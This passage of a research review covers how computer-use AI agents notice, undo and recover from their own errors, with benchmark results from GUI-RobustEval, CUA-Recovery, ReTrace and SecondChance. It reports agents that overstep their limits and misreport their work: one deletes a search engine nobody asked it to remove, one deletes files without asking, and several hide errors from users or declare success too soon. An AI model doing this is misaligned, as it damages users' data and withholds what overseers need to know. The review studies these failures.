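6. A language model reads the agent's first thoughts after the takeover and judges whether they acknowledge a problem in the earlier work. The share of cases in which they do is the awareness rate.
7. The agent works until it stops or runs out of steps, and a separate check decides whether it completed the task.

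The horizon is a property of the failure, but the researchers choose the depth, which is the number of steps between the failure and the point where the agent takes over. In the Sweetgreen task, an agent at depth 0 takes over just after the failed attempt to open the order history. At depth 25, it also inherits 25 steps of work that build on that failure.

In an example from Bu and colleagues' slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, models take over a recorded attempt to stop Chrome from opening funbrain.com at every launch. The agent in the recording had already chosen the correct setting, but it then selected a different startup option and went into the search engine settings. OpenCUA took over there and deleted Bing from the list of search engines, which the user had not asked for. A model trained on examples of recovery instead went back to the startup page and removed funbrain.com.

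### Results from GUI-RobustEval

Bu and colleagues built the GUI-RobustEval benchmark from about 1,500 failed attempts by 12 agents on OSWorld. It has 1,216 test cases, covering 11 types of error at depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. All the tested agents face the same cases and have a limit of 50 steps, including the inherited steps. The table gives each agent's success rate at each depth, averaged over three runs, and one awareness rate per agent.

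| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 54.9% | 44.6% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT 5.1 alone | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
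| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |

Every agent does much worse at depth 5 than at depth 0. Bu and colleagues suggest that this is because the computer's state drifts further from the goal and the inherited history misleads the agent. At depth 5 the agent also has five fewer of the 50 steps left, but that can hardly explain a fall of 20 points.

The two rows for GPT 5.1 show that systems with equal awareness can differ widely in success. In the combined system, GPT 5.1 decides what to do and Jedi-7B, a grounding model, finds where on the screen to do it. Awareness is about 34% with or without Jedi-7B, as one would expect when the same model does the reasoning, but success is more than twice as high with Jedi-7B at every depth. Bu and colleagues conclude that the combined system perceives errors equally well but recovers from them more effectively.

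Better grounding seems to help with every part of the task, and only slightly more with recovery than with the rest. At depth 5, GPT 5.1 keeps 48% of its depth-0 success rate when it works alone and 52% with Jedi-7B handling grounding.

Comparing two agents, Qwen3-VL-Plus and GPT 5.1 paired with Jedi-7B, gives a rough idea of how much noticing errors helps. They do equally well at depth 0, but Qwen3-VL-Plus notices almost twice as many errors. At depth 5 it leads by only 4.4 points. The agents also differ in other ways, which may hide some of the benefit.

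### What depth 0 means

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two incompatible ways. When explaining how they built the benchmark, they say they replay the correct steps, then the root-cause step, then the chosen number of further steps, so at depth 0 the agent would take over just after the mistake. When describing the experiments, they say depth 0 is a "verified-correct prefix only", which contains no mistake.

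The Chrome example supports the second description. The slides label it as depth 5, and it contains five wrong steps, from step 4 to step 8. If the count started after the root-cause step, a depth-5 example would contain six. An error-free depth 0 therefore seems more likely, though one example can't settle how the researchers ran the whole test.

In that case, the first column of the table is a baseline for finishing a task that is still on course, and only the other three columns measure recovery. Qwen3-VL-Plus's completion rate falls 9 points after the first wrong action and another 12.6 over the next four steps. On the other reading, 55.1% is already a recovery rate, and the effect of the first mistake is unknown.

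The awareness rates are also affected, because an agent that takes over an error-free attempt has no error to notice. If the rates include these depth-0 cases and every depth has the same number of cases, an agent that noticed every error and never raised a false alarm would score only 75%.

### Errors of decision and errors of execution

Agents recover from some types of error much more often than from others. The table shows success rates averaged over the test depths and several agents. A failure can have more than one label.

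| Type of error | Failures with this label | Success after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the wrong text | 21 | 45.4% |
| Using the wrong control | 64 | 43.1% |
| An action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
| Missing the intended place on the screen | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipping a necessary step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Using a wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lacking knowledge of the app | 31 | 22.9% |
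| Entering a wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstanding the goal | 23 | 16.7% |
| Working on the wrong file, cells or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failing to stop when done | 13 | 11.1% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that errors in planning and in judging progress are much harder to recover from than errors in execution. The errors that are harder to recover from also tend to be harder to see. A missed click or a button that does nothing usually shows in the next screenshot. An edit to the wrong column looks like any other edit, so the agent has to check it against the user's request to notice the problem.

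The tasks may account for part of the difference. If one agent misunderstood a goal because the wording was ambiguous, the agent that takes over may well misunderstand it too, and would then fail even without an inherited error. Some rows also rest on few failures, such as the 13 in which the agent did not stop.

### Results from CUA-Recovery

GUI-RobustEval goes up to only five steps, far fewer than the median horizon of 17 that Hu and colleagues found. Their test goes up to 25 steps and uses 100 long workflows on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 apps. They built the workflows by chaining tasks from an existing benchmark, MyPCBench, so that the result of one task feeds into the next and a mistake can spread.

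Hu and colleagues made 2,250 takeover states from the 619 failures they had annotated. Each of the six agents resumes only its own failures and can take up to 100 more steps. Each table cell gives the awareness rate and then the success rate, which the paper defines as Pass@3.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 15 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
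| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

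Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest awareness rate, 44.0% at depth 5, but completed none of the tasks at that depth. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. General ability did not reliably predict awareness. Kimi-K3 solves 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors it inherited, while OpenCUA-72B solves only 5.1% and noticed between 14.1% and 26.1%.

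OpenCUA-72B is not necessarily better at spotting errors. The agents face different cases because each resumes its own failures, and a weak agent probably makes more obvious mistakes. Kimi-K3 may have failed mainly where the error was subtle.

Hu and colleagues also told GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not the other four agents, to check the result of every step and never to assume that an action had worked. Part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 may therefore come from the prompt.

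The strong agents also failed so rarely that their rows are based on few cases. The paper's cost figures list 69 takeovers for GPT 5.5, 139 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 175 for Kimi-K3, each spread over six depths, which gives GPT 5.5 about a dozen per depth. Claude Opus 4.8's 7.7% at depth 20 matches one success in 13 cases, so its fall to zero at depth 25 may be due to a single task. The three open models account for the other 1,867 states, or 83% of the benchmark.

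The inherited errors are only part of the reason for the low success rates. A typical workflow combines three MyPCBench tasks. If Kimi-K3 had a 66.9% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, it would complete only 30% of these workflows even from a clean start. A fairer baseline would have each agent resume the same workflow at the same point without the error, but these results do not include one.

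The scoring is also slightly strict. Of the 80 tasks that both people and the language-model judge scored, people accepted 20 as complete and the judge accepted 15, all of them among those 20.

### Noticing an error without repairing it

Hu and colleagues also split the takeover runs by whether the agent had noticed a problem. Agents passed 15.6% of the runs in which they noticed one and 12.2% of the runs in which they did not, with each agent weighted equally. The difference is small but probably real, since all six agents passed more often when they noticed a problem. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

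Even this small difference may overstate the benefit of noticing. Obvious errors are probably easier to notice and to fix, so the runs in which agents noticed the error may have had easier errors. A better test would warn a random half of the agents that the earlier work contains an error. Hu and colleagues wrote such a warning, but the results above come from agents that did not receive it.

These pass rates also do not match the Pass@3 scores in the table. GPT 5.5 passed 34.7% of the runs in which it noticed an error and 31.1% of the others, but its Pass@3 never exceeds 25.5%. Both results cannot come from the same runs if Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, because that share cannot be lower than the average success rate of a single attempt. One passage in the paper's appendix describes the measure as completing a case "in all three runs". If the table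 shows this stricter measure, the chance of recovering at least once in three attempts is higher than 25.5%.

### Why awareness can rise while success falls

In one recorded failure, EvoCUA-32B had to order a trophy for each of the ten categories listed in a document. It counted nine, entered nine as the quantity and placed the order. Just after the miscount, the agent could have fixed the error with one keystroke, but nothing looked wrong. If a later step required matching the trophies to the categories, the missing trophy would be easy to notice, but the agent would have to cancel the order or buy another trophy.

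Context limits also make errors harder to trace. At depth 25, the screenshot of the root cause is no longer in the agent's 20-screenshot history. The agent may see that a total is wrong but not where the wrong number came from. It has to find the source again, correct it, and then correct everything that later steps built on it.

The following figures are invented, but they illustrate the effect. The last column multiplies the three before it.

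| Depth | Notices the problem | Finds the cause after noticing | Repairs all the consequences | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| 25 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% |

The data only weakly support this account. From depth 20 to depth 25, awareness rose and success fell for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but these two agents have the fewest cases. EvoCUA-32B has 613 cases, so its results are steadier. Its awareness rose from 24.7% at depth 0 to 32.7% at depth 20 while its success fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, but awareness and success both fell at depth 25.

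The set of failures also changes with depth. Hu and colleagues leave out a takeover if it would come after the error had become explicit in the original attempt, so the number of states shrinks from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, and those that remain contain the errors that stayed hidden longest. This selection should make awareness fall with depth, so a rise would be some evidence that symptoms build up. But success rates at different depths also come from different sets of tasks. Following the same failures through every depth would avoid this problem.

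The rule also affects how to interpret the low awareness rates. At takeover, clear evidence of the error has either just appeared or not appeared yet. The test therefore mainly measures whether an agent checks earlier work when no obvious problem prompts it to, which is a demanding standard.

### Errors that agents catch by themselves

Takeover tests leave out most of the mistakes that agents correct quickly, because a root cause is by definition an error that the agent did not undo. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 ordinary attempts at desktop and web tasks, including successful ones. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors (52%) without help.

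In one attempt, the agent had to enter a departure airport on Delta Air Lines' website. It selected the browser's address bar at step 3 and typed "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and had the website open again at step 8. When agents recognised an error, they usually did so within about one step. The median time to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the longest recovery took 78 steps.

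| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% |

The newer Claude model made fewer errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nearly the same tasks and recovered from a larger share of those errors. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, its recovery rate was still about 20 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The figure for web tasks may be lower because those recordings had no screenshots, which gave the annotators less evidence.

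The 52% recovery rate and the much lower rates in CUA-Recovery are compatible because they measure different things. Duan and colleagues count every slip, including many that are visible immediately, and check only whether the agent fixed that slip. Hu and colleagues start from errors that had already made the agent fail and require it to finish the whole workflow. Agents thus seem fairly good at catching mistakes that are visible in the next screenshot, and much worse at finding ones that aren't.

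Agents rarely completed a task when they recovered from only some of their errors. They completed 18.0% of these tasks, compared with 60.0% when they recovered from all their errors and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably produce more errors, so the unrepaired errors may not account for the whole difference.

### What an awareness rate can miss

An agent can correct an error without mentioning it. Of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues found, 172 had no observable moment of recognition, even though the annotators also looked for corrective actions. In one pattern, an agent keeps switching between the pages of two products, although it already knows only one fits the budget. It eventually picks that one without mentioning the repeated switching. A test based only on the agent's reasoning would count this as unaware. Such cases may explain some of the successes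 among the unaware runs in CUA-Recovery.

The two takeover tests also differ in how soon the agent must notice the mistake. Bu and colleagues judge awareness from the agent's first thought after the takeover, while Hu and colleagues use the first three. Both tests count an agent as unaware if it works for ten steps, reopens a source document and only then finds the mistake. But the judge in CUA-Recovery is lenient about what counts as awareness, accepting any suspicion about the earlier work even if the agent suspects the wrong step.

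Judging what the agents wrote seems to be less of a problem. GUI-RobustEval used Qwen3-VL-Plus to judge awareness, and people agreed with its verdicts in at least 96% of cases for each of three agents. One of the three was Qwen3-VL-Plus itself, which had the highest awareness rate in the table above, a result that could otherwise suggest a bias towards its own style.

The converted histories are another source of error, because an agent may respond differently to a standardised summary of actions than to its own reasoning, and the conversion may suit some agents better than others. Bu and colleagues apply the same conversion to each agent at every depth, so they consider the decline within one row reliable, but comparisons between rows are less certain.

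Awareness rates also don't count false alarms. An agent that announced a mistake after every takeover would score 100%, but it would keep abandoning correct work. One of the models that Bu and colleagues trained to recover from errors mistook a half-loaded shopping page for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued. If depth 0 in GUI-RobustEval is free of errors, the awareness rate at that depth would measure how often agents raise false alarms.

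A separate monitor could catch problems that the agent misses. Duan and colleagues built a predictor called ReCoF, which uses up to five recent steps to estimate whether the agent will fix an error without help. Depending on the agent, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that went unrepaired, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. But ReCoF starts from a step where annotators have already found an error. In real use, something would first have to detect the error, and a file saved in the wrong folder would be as hard for a monitor to detect as for the agent.

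## Returning to an earlier state

An agent that detects a mistake can sometimes correct it directly, for example by changing a wrong date in an open form. If it has entered the wrong menu or taken several steps based on a wrong choice, it may have to return to a state before the mistake. The four main ways to do this restore different amounts of the device's state.

### Four ways back

| Way back | What it restores | What it costs | Where it fails |
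|---|---|---|---|
| Back button | The previous screen | One action per screen | The app has already saved a change, or a form reopens blank |
| Undo | The content before the last edit in one program | One action per edit | The change affected another program, or the agent has already submitted it |
| Reversing by hand | The changes the agent remembers making | Finding each control again and re-entering the old value | The agent did not see a side effect or did not record the old value |
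| Reset and replay | The whole device, up to a chosen step | Restoring the starting state and repeating every action up to that step | Nobody can reset a live account, or the pages have changed since |

The back button works well if the agent has only been browsing. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally et al., 2026) reports on 1,118 attempts by a website-testing system to go back after a failed step. Going back let the system continue without a completely new plan 90% of the time after scrolling, 88% after clicks that only opened a page or menu, and 41% after submitting or confirming a form. The system used GPT-4V, an old model, so a newer one would probably do better overall. Submitted forms would still be a problem, because going back changes the page but leaves the submitted data on the server.

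Undo can also restore less than it appears to. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed browser tabs containing unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored a draft in a plain text box, but Safari left the box empty. All three browsers lost a draft in a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git, the system programmers use to track changes to files, by undoing a saved change in the middle of a merge. The files returned to their earlier contents, but Git no longer had any record that a merge was in progress.

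Restoring an old copy of a file can destroy work that someone else has done since. In eight of Waghmare and Sufi's test cases, somebody edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the agent's saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's mistake but erased the later edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

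Reset and replay restores the most, but it takes longer as the task gets longer. Going back from step 31 to step 30 means repeating 30 actions, which takes five minutes at ten seconds each. The web agent in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) shortens the replay by loading the nearest earlier page that survives a refresh and repeating only the scrolling and typing done after it. It first tries the replay in a second browser tab, compares the page with a stored copy before each action, and abandons the attempt if they differ. Adding this trial run raised success from 58.7% to 60.0% on 155 tasks, a gain of two tasks.

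Developers therefore tend to have agents try the methods that take the least work first. The web agent in *SynWeaver* (2026) closes any newly opened page, then tries the browser's back button, and replays from the start only if both fail. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes a similar order for phones, where the agent loads a saved snapshot of the whole device only in emulators that provide one. Even using the back button takes some work, and the prompt in *WebRollback* (2025) tells the agent to go back only when it is sure that the current page won't help it complete the task.

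### The same screen with a different state

Suppose an agent has to buy a pair of shoes in size 42 but adds size 41 to the basket by mistake. It presses "back" and sees the same product page as before. It then selects size 42, adds the shoes to the basket and pays. The size 41 pair was still in the basket, so the user has bought two pairs. The same taps would have bought only one pair if the agent had made them before the mistake.

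*Lost in Recovery* turns this idea into a test called ReTrace. An agent has restored an earlier state if the same later actions now lead to the same outcome. In the notation used earlier, where T gives the state that follows an action, the condition is

Φ(T(… T(T(ŝ, aₖ₊₁), aₖ₊₂) …, aₙ)) = 1

Here ŝ is the state after the agent tries to return to step k. The actions aₖ₊₁ to aₙ are the rest of an earlier successful attempt, and Φ is the benchmark's checker, which gives 1 if the task is complete. The screenshot of ŝ must also be almost identical to the original screenshot at step k.

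In the shoe example, the screenshots might match, but replaying the remaining taps would buy two pairs and fail the check. The test can still miss damage that the checker does not cover, such as an unrelated file that the agent overwrote along the way.

### How ReTrace works

The researchers used OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. They tested three general models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B) and two that developers had trained specifically to operate computers (EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5, the latter only on OSWorld). Each test case goes through the following steps:

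1. The agent attempts a task, and the researchers keep the attempt if it succeeds.
2. They replay the recorded actions three times from the start and discard the attempt unless all three replays succeed.
3. They pick a step from the attempt as the target and replay the actions up to it.
4. They prompt a copy of the agent to go off course on purpose. It usually takes one action in the short test and up to five in the long one.
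5. The agent takes over. In the unprompted condition it simply carries on with the task. In the prompted condition it receives a screenshot of the target and an instruction to return to it.
6. The researchers compare the screenshots, replay the remaining actions and run the checker.

The second step also shows that replay can be unreliable. Only 64.4% of the cases remained after this step, although the tests ran on isolated virtual machines with a ten-second pause after every action. For UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld, 18% remained.

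ReTrace uses deliberate errors, unlike the takeover tests of Hu and Bu and their colleagues, so it gives little information about the mistakes agents actually make. But because the errors are deliberate, the researchers know exactly which state the agent should restore.

### Resuming or starting over

A separate experiment measured how much a perfect return to an earlier state would help. The researchers took 83 OSWorld attempts in which EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to find the step where each went wrong. They then restored the computer themselves and gave the agent five new tries from each of four starting points: the beginning of the task, the step just before the error, a random step before the error, and a step chosen by a language model.

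All three later starting points beat a full restart. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two tries and shrank with more tries. This makes sense because a restart discards correct work, which the agent may then get wrong. Even returning to a random earlier step worked better than restarting, so the agent may not need to find the ideal point. It does need to go back far enough, which requires at least a rough idea of where the error happened.

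### Whether agents go back unprompted

When left to continue the task, agents rarely ended up in the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average in the main test. The researchers repeated the OSWorld test on three samples of cases with different step limits.

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
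| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The researchers interpret the falling rates as evidence that extra steps do not help agents recover. A simpler explanation is that the test checks the state in which the agent stops. An agent that closes the wrong menu in one step and continues the task for the next nine has recovered, but it fails the screenshot comparison because it has moved past the target state. An agent that fixes its mistake without going back also fails. The two-step figures are therefore probably the fairest, but they still measure how often agents return to a particular state, which is only one way to recover.

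Asking agents to return to an earlier state raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the two benchmarks. The paper concludes that agents have an ability to recover that they don't normally use. That is plausible, but the prompted agents also received a picture of the state to restore and had a reason to stop once they reached it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the request from the effects of this other help.

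The paper also reports that the two specialised agents gained least, and suggests that training on attempts that only move forward may weaken the ability to go back. EvoCUA-32B's results fit this explanation, since it never exceeded 4.4% on the short OSWorld test under four different model settings, even with the target described to it. UI-TARS-1.5's results fit less well, since it reached 27% to 32% on the same test, compared with 7% to 12% unprompted. The researchers did not test either model before its specialised training, so the difference could also come from the underlying models.

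ReTrace's verdicts are reasonable but rather strict. It counts a return as a failure whenever its two checks disagree. People agreed with that verdict in 81.2% of such cases, which suggests that the rest were real recoveries. In 50 cases where ReTrace and GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts, people agreed with ReTrace 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

### Whether going back helps to finish the task

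The researchers then added recovery to ordinary OSWorld attempts. A separate model, Qwen3.6-Plus, checked each step for errors and chose a point to return to. The agent had ten steps to get back there before it continued with the task. The table gives the average of two runs and the spread reported in the paper.

| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 71.8% ± 1.5 | +1.5 |
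| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% ± 0.6 | 41.6% ± 4.1 | +2.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 17.3% ± 1.6 | 15.7% ± 0.7 | −1.5 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% ± 4.4 | 51.6% ± 2.5 | −3.3 |

The paper presents this as evidence that accurate recovery improves results and weak recovery harms them. The results fit that claim, but two runs are too few to establish it. The spread implies that the weaker of the two Qwen3.5-9B runs with recovery scored at most 38.6%, no better than the average without recovery. In all four rows, the scores with and without recovery overlap, so the losses are as uncertain as the gains.

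A second experiment gives somewhat better support. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B three times with each of four ways of describing the target. All four beat the 39.4% baseline, by 2.1 points on average. The best, which showed the agent its history only up to the target step, reached 44.3% ± 1.9. Choosing the best of four variants exaggerates its advantage, but the 4.9-point gain is large compared with the spread.

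Neither experiment shows that going back caused the improvement. The system also received warnings from Qwen3.6-Plus when something was wrong, and these alone may have helped a small model such as Qwen3.5-9B. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same warnings but let it continue from where it was.

### When the agent's history no longer matches the computer

After each attempted return, the system cut the agent's history back to the target step and told the agent that the environment had been restored, even when the return had failed. In one example, an agent had to change a document's font. A terminal window covered the list of fonts after the return, but the agent scrolled down as if the list were still open. In another, the mouse pointer happened to be over the button that aligns text to the right, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

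In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch in agents that call software functions directly. They stopped an agent after it had saved a wrong value, left the value in place and edited only the history. When they added a truthful note giving the correct value beside the record of the error, the next model got 66% of the remaining items right, compared with 51% after a neutral note. This suggests that a history that describes a mistake accurately is useful while the mistake's effects remain.

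*AgentRewind* (2026) instead restores the agent's history and its environment together, so that the two match. It also keeps a separate memory of the abandoned attempt. Without that memory, an agent that returns to an earlier state could easily make the same choice again.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting the only copy of a file breaks the first condition. Sending a message breaks the third, even if the agent deletes it a minute later. Waghmare and Sufi also sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

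| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a page | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a confidential document | Never act without the user's authorisation |

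How reversible a purchase is depends on the shop's refund policy, so the agent can't rely on the button's label. Automatic warnings have the same problem. Dihan and colleagues' agent flags most button clicks and presses of Enter as possibly permanent, except for labels such as "back" or "search". After the action, it checks whether the browser sent a request of the kind that usually changes stored data. Only about 37% of the flagged actions sent one. Once the agent has made a permanent change, it no longer treats any earlier page as one it can return to.

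Agents do not always pause before such actions. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was told to archive one file and then delete everything in the documents folder. It did so without asking, and deleted the archive it had just made. In one test condition in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B often cancelled one of two matching records. In 63% of the attempts in which it acted, it mentioned the other match only after the cancellation.

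A missing confirmation can also lead an agent to repeat an action that has already succeeded. If a payment page freezes after the agent presses "Pay", the payment may or may not have gone through, and a second press could charge the user twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) simulated this by letting an action succeed but hiding the confirmation from the agent. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was hidden, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time on tasks they could otherwise do. Simply retrying caused a duplicate action in 53.3% of runs.

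The main study used two small Llama models that called functions directly, but runs with larger commercial models showed the same gap. Some services prevent duplicates by giving each request a unique key. On the two payment tasks with such keys, all the agents that could do the task recovered. An agent working through the screen usually can't control these keys, so it would have to check the order history before trying again.

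Few systems help undo effects outside the agent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep long-term memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a system that operates software through the screen. Before rolling back a task, it shows the user which steps it would restore and which effects it cannot reverse.

### SecondChance: correcting an error and finishing the job

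*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) measures both whether agents complete the task and whether they repair the damage from an error. It tests agents that call functions directly, so the results don't reflect the difficulty of finding controls on a screen. The tasks come from three existing benchmarks: τ²-bench, which simulates customer service; BFCL, which consists of sequences of user requests; and AppWorld, which covers personal apps such as those for payments.

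Dokme and colleagues collected 4,568 attempts by ten open models and selected 129 errors the agents had made themselves. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the action had succeeded. For each error, they restored the history and the software's state just after the mistake and had 12 models continue from there. Beforehand, they demonstrated that 57 of the errors could be fixed and proved that 15 could not, but they could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable.

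The benchmark scores several outcomes separately:

- **Correction:** whether the effect of the error is gone at the end.
- **Protected state:** whether the agent left intact the data it was not supposed to change.
- **Disclosure:** whether the agent told the user about the error, in the tasks that have a simulated user.
- **Task success:** whether the agent completed the original task.

A complete recovery requires all of these. In tasks with a user, the agent must also meet the user's goal, follow the rules and make no false claims. Each model was tested on each error with four levels of help. The table pools results for the 12 models across all three benchmarks, though GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model, ran only on τ²-bench and BFCL.

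| Help given | All models, corrected | All models, complete recovery | GPT-6.1-Sol, corrected | GPT-6.1-Sol, complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| The location of the wrong action | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| A description of the error and guidance on repairing it | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

CUA-Recovery left open whether agents would do better if they were told about the error. Here, telling them that an error had occurred hardly changed anything, and neither did telling them exactly where it was. Most models evidently also needed to be told how to repair it. GPT-6.1-Sol was a partial exception because each level of help raised its correction rate on τ²-bench, from 24% with no help to 42% with full guidance.

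The overall rates understate how well agents recover because they include errors that nobody could have fixed. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-Sol completed 54% of recoveries with guidance. Newer models also seem to be improving quickly. Dokme and colleagues ran three attempts per model at each of the 18 fixable τ²-bench errors. Without guidance, GPT-5.5 recovered completely in none of its 54 attempts and GPT-6.1-Sol in 20. With guidance, GPT-5.5 recovered completely in 21 and GPT-6.1-Sol in 44. The study included no Claude or Gemini models, and these 18 errors come from only 14 tasks.

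Agents often completed the task without correcting the error, or the reverse. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 attempts that passed the task's own test left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. With guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors in τ²-bench but never met the user's goal afterwards. Agents also sometimes undid their corrections, as in 13 of the 84 BFCL attempts with guidance that had corrected the error at some point.

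Most models also failed to tell the user about the error. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-Sol told the user in 74% of attempts without guidance. No other model in the main study did so in more than 6%, even after a notice. With guidance, six models told the user in more than 60% of attempts, but several of them corrected the error far less often. One of the six, gpt-oss-20b, told the user in 61% of attempts and corrected none of the errors.

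Dokme and colleagues also examined how long 30 of the BFCL errors remained fixable. Fourteen were still fixable at the end of the original attempt, and nine became unfixable as soon as the agent made the mistake. They could not tell for the other seven. In one of the nine, a user asked the agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist, but the agent placed an order to buy one share. It could cancel the order but not remove it from the record, so the benchmark counts the error as unfixable. A user would probably accept a cancellation made before the purchase went through.

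## Trying another route and deciding when to stop

After backing out of a wrong turn, an agent has to choose a different option. Eventually it also has to decide that the task is finished or cannot be done. Some agents repeat an action that had no effect, or change only a detail, such as clicking a few pixels to the left, when the whole approach is wrong. Others declare success too soon, as Mobile-Agent-V2 did in every exploration task it failed on MobileBench-OL.

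### How often agents repeat themselves

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) measured repetition in three small open models on OSWorld. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in two larger commercial models. *BrowserForge* (2026) and *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) give figures for web agents. These sources count repetition in different ways, so only rows from the same source are comparable.

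| Agent | What counts as repetition | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | The same action as in the step before | 32.1% of steps | Lee and Choi |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | The same action as in the step before | 29.8% of steps | Lee and Choi |
| OpenCUA-7B | The same action as in the step before | 7.1% of steps | Lee and Choi |
| Standard WebArena agent | A repeated action | 21% of actions | *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* |
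| Web agent that plans every step in advance | A repeated action | 19% of actions | *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* |
| BrowserForge-4B | Four or more clicks on one spot with no change | 29% of attempts | *BrowserForge* |
| BrowserForge-4B | Three or more presses of "back" | 22% of attempts | *BrowserForge* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A detected loop | 20.7% of failed attempts | Han and colleagues |
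| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A detected loop | 12.1% of failed attempts | Han and colleagues |

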